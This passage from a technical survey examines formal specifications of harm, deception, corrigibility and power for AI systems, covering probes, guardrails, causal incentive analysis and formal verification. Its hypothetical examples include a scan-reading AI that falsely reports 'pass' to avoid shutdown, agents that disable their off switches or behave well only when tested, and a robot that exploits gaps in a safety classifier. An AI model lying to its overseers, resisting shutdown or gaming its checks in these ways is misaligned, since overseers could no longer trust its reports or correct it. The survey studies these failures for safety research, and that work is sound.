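Testing such a probe requires examples in which people already know what the network believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such examples are hard to get. A network might produce a falsehood strategically or by reflex, and people can't tell which without knowing its beliefs. Researchers who study deception in animals have the same problem. If someone asks a network to play a character who lies, it is unclear whether the network takes the scenario to be real.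 An instruction meant to make the network lie might also change its beliefs, in which case its false statement would be sincere.

The paper adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This is a sensible working rule, but it makes belief a matter of degree, while a specification needs a variable with a definite value. On a rival view, a belief also requires an internal structure that represents the proposition. A probe might find a structure that tracks whether a sentence is true, but the network may not act on it.

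Many researchers avoid the problem by leaving intent out of the definition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does so because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Leaving intent out makes experiments possible, but a proof using such a definition would not show that a system never tries to deceive anyone.

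A good probe could still be useful even if none of this is settled. Suppose one catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest statements, and one statement in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 statements, it flags 95 of the 100 lies and 999 honest statements. Fewer than one flag in ten is correct. That may be good enough for choosing transcripts for people to read, but the probe misses five lies, and it might miss many more from a system trained to avoid it. To use the probe in a proof, developers would need an upper limit on its errors that holds for every input the system might receive.

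### What behaviour reveals about an agent's world model

If nobody can read a system's beliefs directly, its past decisions might still show how it will act. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind work out how much they can show. They make four assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings.
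- It chooses whatever maximises its expected utility in that model.
- Observers can see this utility in the data.
- The system is "grounded", so its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the environment where people have observed it.

Even under the generous assumptions that a system is competent and that people know its goal, its decisions in a new environment may be impossible to predict.

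In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Forty per cent of patients have blood pressure in a particular range. The AI has learned these results correctly:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In the range, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| In the range, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Outside the range, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Outside the range, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

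Treatment A has a recovery rate of 40 per cent and treatment B has one of 60 per cent, so the AI chooses B. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that moves their blood pressure into the range. This changes nothing for the 40 per cent who were already in the range. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would do with their blood pressure in the range, so the AI's model might predict that anywhere from none to all of them recover. The predicted recovery rate could then be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent for treatment A and from 40 to 100 per cent for treatment B. These ranges overlap, so observers can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the table exactly. The recovery rates are 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B in one model, and 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B in the other.

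Their first theorem states exactly when observers can rule a decision out. In an example like this one, where the AI learns nothing else about the patient, they can rule out A if

P(in range and recovers | B) > P(in range and recovers | A) + P(outside range | A)

The left side is the worst that the AI could expect from B in the new environment, and the right side is the best it could expect from A. Here, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so the test fails. If 90 per cent of patients had been in the range at the start, and 80 per cent of those recovered on B against 40 per cent on A, the left side would be 0.72 and the right side 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46. The test would then pass, and observers could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

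Watching the system in several environments narrows the ranges, as does knowing which variables share hidden causes. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, we can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour we observe. Telling the AI how common each blood pressure has become may not be enough. In another version of the example, the share of patients with blood pressure in the range rises to 90 per cent, and the AI might still expect B to be worse than A by as much as 0.55.

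Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. In the example with the second drug, the AI might expect B to be worse than A by at most 0.4. If its probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance, the figure rises to 0.55. If the AI instead pursues a goal of its own that agrees with recovery in at least 90 per cent of cases where patients recover, the figure is 0.64. If its goal has no known connection to recovery, the figure is 1, the largest possible, and past behaviour does not help with prediction.

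Bellot and colleagues also ask how much harm the AI expects to cause according to its own model. For a decision d, a baseline decision d₀ and a utility Y that is either 0 or 1, they define the harm gap as

Ω = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d)}]

where Y(d) is the result the same person would get under decision d, and the average uses the AI's model. This is the expected harm of the Richens formula for outcomes that are simply good or bad. Behaviour limits it to a range:

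max{0, E[Y | d₀] − E[Y | d]} ≤ Ω ≤ min{E[Y | d₀], 1 − E[Y | d]}

The theorem as printed has E[Y | d] where it should have the failure rate, 1 − E[Y | d]. If both decisions always succeeded, the printed version would put the harm at 1 or more, although neither decision would hurt anyone. The corrected version implies that, in the environment where people observed the AI, the AI might believe that choosing B over A harms anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients. After the second drug arrives, the same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 60 per cent.

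Fairness is even harder to infer. It depends on whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, and any behaviour is consistent with both perfect fairness and serious unfairness.

The harm gap measures what the system expects, which may differ from what happens. A grounded AI has the right probabilities for each treatment but may be wrong about which patients would have recovered on the other one, just as both models of the houseplant fitted the same data. A specification that limits the harm gap therefore limits how much the system knowingly harms people. This is useful, but proving that a system meets the specification requires access to its internal world model. Bellot and colleagues see their results as a reason to design and infer such models explicitly, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

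### Whether a modified agent stays corrigible

An agent may also change after people have checked it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi considers an attacker who overwrites an agent's five utilities. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the resulting agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes (the halting problem). For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its own off switch if the program finishes. A general test for corrigibility would reveal whether the program finishes, so no such test can exist. For example, if the program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, nobody knows whether the agent will ever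 disable its switch, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. Nayebi adds that a verifier able to consult existing oversight schemes, such as debates between AI systems before a judge, would face the same limit.

The theorem covers arbitrary agents running for an unlimited time, so developers could still try to prove that a particular agent is corrigible, and refuse to run any agent without such a proof. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves like this, so he limits the time instead. He claims that a verifier can efficiently decide, with a small chance of error, whether an agent has exactly zero probability of violating corrigibility within a fixed number of steps. The developer could also convince an outside auditor of the result without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data.

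The claim of exactly zero is too strong. Suppose an agent sets 300 yes-or-no variables at random and disables its switch only if they satisfy a certain logical formula. Its chance of doing so is zero exactly when no setting satisfies the formula, and most computer scientists believe there is no efficient method for deciding whether one does. If just one setting works, the chance is about one in 10⁹⁰, and no feasible number of trial runs would reveal it. The privacy protection adds noise to the verifier's measurements, which makes detection even harder.

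Trial runs can support a weaker claim. About 3 million runs without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a violation in any run is below one in a million, provided that the runs resemble real use. Like other testing, this will miss an agent that waits until one step after the time limit to commit a violation, or one that recognises the test and behaves well during it. The verifier also has to be able to recognise a violation. Nayebi's definition for many rounds forbids any move that increases the expected loss of human control more than doing nothing would, and designers have to set in advance how much control each possible action would take away.

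### What proof assistants contain so far

No one seems to have published a formalisation of any of the four concepts in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), although someone may have put one in a code repository without writing a paper. Researchers have mainly formalised the theory of causation on which several of the definitions rest.

Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, formalised interventions in Lean. Textbooks describe setting a variable either as deleting the arrows that lead into it or as replacing its equation with a constant. Makhija proved that both leave the same pattern of dependence between variables. Makhija also proved that an intervention can affect an outcome only if it sets the outcome itself or a variable with a path of real dependence to the outcome. So if nothing an agent controls has such a path to its off switch, the agent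 can't affect the switch in that model.

The models in this work have no probabilities, so we would have to add them to use the Richens formula. Actual causation needs much less, because condition AC2 only concerns what happens when we set certain variables in a case whose background is known. On this basis, writing Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition of harm in Lean would probably be a small project.

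In *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026), Zhang, Luo and colleagues used Rocq to verify d-separation, a condition researchers use to decide whether an experiment controls for enough confounding variables. They proved that it matches a definition inspired by noninterference, the security property that secret inputs never influence public outputs. Tan and Syrgkanis released Causalean, a Lean library for causal inference, with *CausalSmith* (2026). *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) used Causalean in about 900 lines of Lean to check an argument about when observations are enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

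Two other projects come closer to the ethical concepts but prove something different. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms amount to maximising expected utility. The paper also adds a "deference principle" that derives an agent's preferences from a human's. This differs from corrigibility, which is meant for cases where that derivation has gone wrong.

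*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) contains an Isabelle proof that lying is prohibited. The paper adds about 100 lines to an existing logic of obligation, including Kant's rule that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow. The proof assumes a convention of trust between speakers, and it distinguishes lies from jokes because only lies depend on being believed. Its definition of deception leaves out the liar's intent, and the proof doesn't show that any particular system refrains from lying.

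Writing the definitions in Lean would expose gaps in them, but it wouldn't show whether they are the right ones. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory with AI help, three false statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The AI kept failing to prove them and restructuring its proofs until a human found counterexamples. The failed proofs were at least a sign of the errors, because a false statement has no valid proof. A bad definition of harm may give no such sign, for example when it uses the system's own current policy as the default action.

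### A system that must report its own poor results

All four concepts apply to the system that reads scans. Each morning it tests itself, then reports "pass" or "fail" to the staff, who may shut it down. The test result is poor one day in ten. On those days the system misreads 20 per cent of scans if left on. On other days it gives every patient a prompt, correct reading. If the staff shut it down, doctors read every scan correctly, but the delay harms 5 per cent of patients. A patient's utility is 1 for a prompt, correct reading and 0 for a misreading or a harmful delay. The system earns 1 for each day it stays on and 0 for each day it is off.

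If no report arrives, the staff leave the system on, because patients then average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, compared with 0.95 with the system off. They also leave it on after a "pass" and shut it down after a "fail". On a poor day, the system can report a true "fail" or a false "pass".

**Harm.** If the default action is to tell the truth, the false report has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 per patient, assuming that misreadings and harmful delays are independent. If the default is to send nothing, the false report causes no harm, because the system would have stayed on anyway. The truthful report then has an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per patient, from patients who are harmed by a delay but whose scans the faulty system would have read correctly. With this default, the false report would meet a zero-harm specification and the truthful report would not. An agent with a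 harm penalty would still tell the truth if its harm aversion was below 3.75, because the truthful report has an expected benefit of 0.19 per patient.

Under the definition based on actual causation, with a timely and correct scan reading as the default, no report satisfies "never strictly harm anyone". The lie strictly harms patients whose scans are misread, and the truth strictly harms some of those who have to wait.

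**Deception.** Let φ be "the system passed today's test", and let the reference policy be truthful reporting. A system that always reports "pass" earns 1 a day, and an honest one averages 0.9. If we guarantee that the staff leave the system on, honesty also earns 1, so the system's reason for lying was to stay on. The staff believe φ, which is false, and the system reports "pass" whether or not φ is true. All three conditions hold, so the lie is deception. But if the system gained nothing from staying on and reported "pass" because of a bug, the definition would find no deception, though the staff would be equally misled. To tell these cases apart, a verifier has to know what the network is trying to achieve.

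**Corrigibility.** The false report prevents a press of the shutdown button, and the truthful report causes one. The Soares demands are against both preventing and causing a press. A verifier that treated them as absolute bans would reject both reports.

Both satisfy Carey and Everitt's definition. A system that always reports "pass" would obey a shutdown request. The staff count as vigilant because leaving the system on is the better choice given what they can see. Shutting it down would leave patients with a positive utility. Yet patients average 0.98 under this policy and 0.995 under an honest one.

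Nayebi's truthfulness utility penalises the false report. But it gives the highest score when every message the assistant sends is true, and also when the assistant sends none. Whether the assistant reports anything therefore depends on its other utilities, and the low-impact utility could penalise a report that leads to a shutdown.

**Power.** Suppose staying on leaves the system with three lasting options, as in the fork example, so its POWER is 3/4 if it stays on and 1/2 if the staff shut it down. A rule against increasing POWER allows the lie, because the lie only preserves the POWER the system already has. A rule to choose whichever report leads to less POWER forbids the lie, but it would also require the system to report "fail" when the true result is a pass. Attainable utility preservation, with sending nothing as its baseline, penalises the truth but not the lie, because shutdown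 changes how well the system could pursue its other goals.

| Specification | Inputs that people must supply | False "pass" | True "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, compared with a default action of sending nothing | Default action, patients' utility, joint distribution of outcomes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No strict harm, by actual causation | Default wellbeing, list of actions, causal model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
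| No deception | Proposition φ, reference policy, staff's policy, system's utility | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No preventing or causing a press | Effect of each report on the button | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Shutdown instructability | Human utility, what staff observe and how they respond | Allowed | Allowed |
| No increase in POWER | States, range of goals, discount factor | Allowed | Allowed |
| No AUP penalty | Auxiliary goals, baseline, length of lookahead | Allowed | Forbidden |

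The sharpest conflict is between honesty and the first kind of harm specification. On a poor day, a system that must avoid both deception and any harm relative to silence has to stay silent. The staff then leave a faulty system running.

The hospital can remove that conflict by having staff shut the system down whenever no report arrives. Compared with silence, a truthful "fail" then causes no harm and doesn't make a press more likely, while a false "pass" has an expected harm of 0.19. Under the definition based on actual causation, telling the truth still harms people who have to wait, unless the modellers remove lying from the list of alternatives. Attainable utility preservation no longer penalises a truthful "fail", but it now penalises a truthful "pass" on the nine days in ten when the system works, because the report keeps the system on.

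## Specifications that do not define the concept

Some researchers look for guarantees that don't depend on a general definition of harm or deception. One approach is to let the designer name the harmful event. Others are to prove a stricter condition that is easier to state, prove something much narrower, or train a neural network to recognise the difficult concept.

### Harm as an event that the designer names

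*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) represents harm by a variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. H could stand for any of the earlier definitions or for something simpler, such as "a patient dies". A guardrail, a program that vets each action before an agent takes it, has to keep the probability of harm low even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

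The guardrail begins with a list of theories, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose three theories remain, and they disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 2.3 per cent. If C is true, this is a dangerous underestimate. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent. With α at 0.01, it also keeps C and puts the chance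 at 90 per cent.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure, for any action at any time. A simpler theorem covers data drawn independently from a fixed source. In that case the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which here is C. This works only once there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is needed.

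Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the list. To choose α, developers would also need to know roughly how much prior probability the true theory has. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, which is a common way to favour simple theories. A theory 100 bits long, or about a dozen typed characters, then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For 95 per cent confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². An α that small would make the list so long that it would probably include theories under which almost any action is harmful.

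The experiment shows this tension on a small scale. An agent chooses among a machine's ten levers for up to 25 steps. Each lever has a random selection of ten features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are also on a hidden list. If a reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's reward conflicts with safety by design. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start, so α has to be below about one in 20,000 for 95 per cent confidence.

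In results averaged over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The theorem gives no guarantee if α is above one in 1,024, so the settings it covers probably left the agent little to do. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm. Taking an action at that limit on each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

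This method requires data about when harm occurs, though not a written definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. The theories "H is 1 when harm occurs" and "H is 1 when somebody records harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the records become inaccurate, as in the warehouse with the tedious reporting form, the data start to favour the second theory. A low enough α keeps both theories on the list until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then try to prevent the tampering.

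### Harm stated in ordinary language

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer state H in words, for example "a user suffers severe harm to their mental health". A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that such statements are true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a web page claiming the Earth is flat is recorded only as something somebody wrote. This is meant to make the Predictor estimate whether a reply will harm the user, rather than predict what people would say about the reply.

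Before releasing an output, the guardrail compares the Predictor's estimates of H with and without the release:

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)}

Q is the Predictor's probability, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. The guardrail withholds the output if Δ is at least a threshold α, which is unrelated to the α in the earlier method.

The Predictor is supposed to consider several readings of H unless the data rule them out. Suppose it gives a weight of 80 per cent to a narrow reading of "harm", on which a reply leaves the chance of harm at 1 per cent, and 20 per cent to a broad reading, on which the reply raises the chance from 1 to 21 per cent. The averaged chance rises from 1 to 5 per cent, so Δ is about 1.65 and a guardrail with α at 1 withholds the reply. If the broad reading had a weight of only 2 per cent, the averaged chance would rise to 1.4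 per cent, Δ would be about 0.34, and the guardrail would release the reply. Because it averages over readings, the guardrail can release a harmful reply when the designers meant a reading to which the Predictor gives little weight. The 2024 method avoided this kind of error by using the plausible theory that gave the highest chance of harm.

The threshold limits how much releasing a reply can multiply the odds of harm. With α at 1, the guardrail blocks a reply that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million, but releases one that raises it from 50 to 70 per cent. Designers might well want it to release the first and block the second.

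Comparing each release with withholding it also reintroduces the problem of the default. In the hospital example, let H be "this patient's scan is misread or harmfully delayed". Whether the faulty system sends nothing or falsely reports a "pass", the staff leave it on, so Δ is zero and the guardrail allows the lie. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

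Small increases can also add up. If α is 0.1 and each of 100 replies adds 0.05 to the log-odds of H, every reply passes, but together they raise the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to about 1.5 per cent. The paper therefore sets a second threshold for the whole period of use, and calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than this. The paper has to assume that even an ideal Predictor would stay below the second threshold.

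The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained Predictors by how far their answers are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on R and C, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be computed directly in practice.

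The paper argues that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor has to make many coordinated mistakes. To let a chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful. A Predictor that classifies emotional dependence as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason. R would then be at least as large as the share of untrained Predictors with that misconception.

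The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would infer from the training data. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that misses it counts as safe.

The paper leaves the choice of H to people. Choosing an H that could withstand optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem", but Bengio and colleagues think an imperfect H is good enough because nobody trains the Predictor to get around it. That is a fair point about the Predictor, but their design also allows a separate, untrusted agent to propose actions for the guardrail to vet, and that agent would have a reason to look for harmful actions that H doesn't cover.

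### Conditions stricter than safety requires

A developer could instead prove a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the AI system has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. The developer would not need to define harm, because the system would have no reason to do anything to anyone. It would also have no reason to do useful tasks that change the outside world, such as tidying a room.

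A more practical version covers only some parts of the world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find an agent's possible incentives from a diagram of its decisions, its utility and the variables between them. Whatever the equations and probabilities are, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. A verifier can therefore rule out an incentive by tracing arrows, which is far easier than computing counterfactual harm.

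Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this test to what they call delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, which are easy to damage on purpose and hard to write a suitable reward for. The dangerous path exists in most real settings, so they change what the agent maximises. The agent scores each action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under a default action. Sahbane and colleagues used the same method of removing causal paths against deception.

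Suppose a news app chooses what to recommend to a user today, and the choice affects her tastes tomorrow. The default is varied news.

| Recommended today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary score | Score with tastes held at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied news | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Outrage | 5 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| An introduction to opera | 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

An app that maximises clicks recommends articles that provoke outrage, because they make the user easier to please later. If the app's objective holds her tastes at the default, it recommends varied news instead. But it then also has no incentive to recommend an introduction to opera, even if she has asked for help learning to enjoy it. This condition does not distinguish manipulating someone's tastes from helping her develop them, because it was designed to avoid defining the difference.

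The condition isn't always sufficient for safety either. If outrage brought 7 clicks today, it would score 7 + 6 = 13 and the app would recommend it. The user's tastes would change just as much as before, but now as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They call proving stability an open challenge. It would also require someone to judge which changes in a person's tastes are bad, a judgement the method was meant to make unnecessary.

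The scores in the last column also depend on what the user's tastes would have been. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such counterfactuals, except for effects over a single time step. The method therefore needs a trusted causal model, as counterfactual harm does.

The 2026 Predictor relies on a similar condition. Its training must not reward it for any result of releasing its answers. This removes a reason to manipulate people, but it also stops developers from rewarding a medical Predictor when its advice helps patients. They can only add the results to the data for a later version, as ordinary facts to be explained.

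### Narrow properties

Some useful properties involve no disputed concept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several near-term projects of this kind, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a set area or after a set time.

No one seems to have published such a proof for a DNA synthesiser, but proofs exist for related problems. Engineers have verified software such as the seL4 microkernel. They have also proved that robots avoid collisions and that controllers keep drones within a safe region, though these proofs always rely on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Researchers have solved simple cases of translating a program into another language with a guarantee that it still does the same thing. Attackers have nevertheless broken into some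 verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their hardware, so Dalrymple and colleagues favour building verified systems up from simple hardware that has its own proofs. This hardware would include sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

A proof about a synthesiser would have a great advantage over most of the definitions in earlier sections, because it would hold whatever the AI system ordering the DNA believed or wanted, even if that system was deceptive. But the theorem would refer to a list of sequences, not to pathogens. Biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list and how similar a variant must be to count as a match. The proof also wouldn't cover a synthesiser in another laboratory, or any harm that doesn't involve DNA.

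A chip that provably halts when it receives a signal would similarly provide a small part of corrigibility. As with the small shutdown module that Carey recommends, the developer would still need to prove that the system could not get around the chip, for example through a copy running elsewhere. A developer could prove a hundred properties like these, and each might be worth having. But to conclude that the system was safe, the developer would need to argue that the properties covered every serious way the system could do harm, which requires some general idea of harm.

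For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose one set of ranked rules for the conditions the car was designed for and a smaller core set for all others. While the car is moving, monitors check the assumptions behind the proof and switch to a backup system if those assumptions no longer hold. This is a sensible way to deal with an imperfect world model, but even a narrow rule such as "do not hit a pedestrian" depends on recognising pedestrians, and nobody can write a formula that picks them out in a camera image.

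### Learned components inside a formula

A neural network can provide the missing part of the formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls such a component a "specification network". Take the household robot whose arm must move slowly near people. Let g(x) be a trained classifier's confidence that image x contains a person, and let f(x) be the arm speed that a second network chooses. The specification is

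for every image x, if g(x) ≥ 0.9, then f(x) ≤ 10 cm per second

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* shows how to turn statements like this into a form that existing tools for verifying neural networks can check. A successful check proves that, for every possible image, the controller network slows the arm whenever the classifier network reports a person with enough confidence. People still have to trust that the classifier reports a person when there is one. If the classifier never reports anyone, every controller satisfies the specification.

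The same applies to a classifier for harm or deception. Its definition is spread across the examples that people chose and labelled to train it, so nobody can inspect the definition in the way that critics of Beckers and colleagues could inspect H1 and find the case of the stolen money.

Some research that combines logic with neural networks proves less than this. A case study in *NeuroStrata* (2025) describes a traffic scene with a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "at some point, this happens". A network turns video into a graph of objects and their relations, and is trained to reduce any mismatch between the graph and the formula. This training doesn't guarantee that the graphs will always fit the formula. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to verify the logic and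 generate the code that applies it when training a network to plan paths. The proof rules out mistakes in translating the logic into code, but doesn't show that the trained network's paths obey the rules.

A learned component is also vulnerable to the system it is supposed to constrain. Suppose the robot's classifier misses a person in 1 per cent of camera views, and the robot can approach a task in 200 ways, each with a different view. The robot works faster when the classifier reports nobody. If the errors are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that the classifier misses the person in at least one view. A robot that simulates all 200 approaches and picks the fastest will therefore move its arm at full speed near a person in up to 87 per cent of such tasks, while still satisfying the specification. Tests on randomly chosen views would not show this risk, because they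 would measure only the classifier's 1 per cent error rate.
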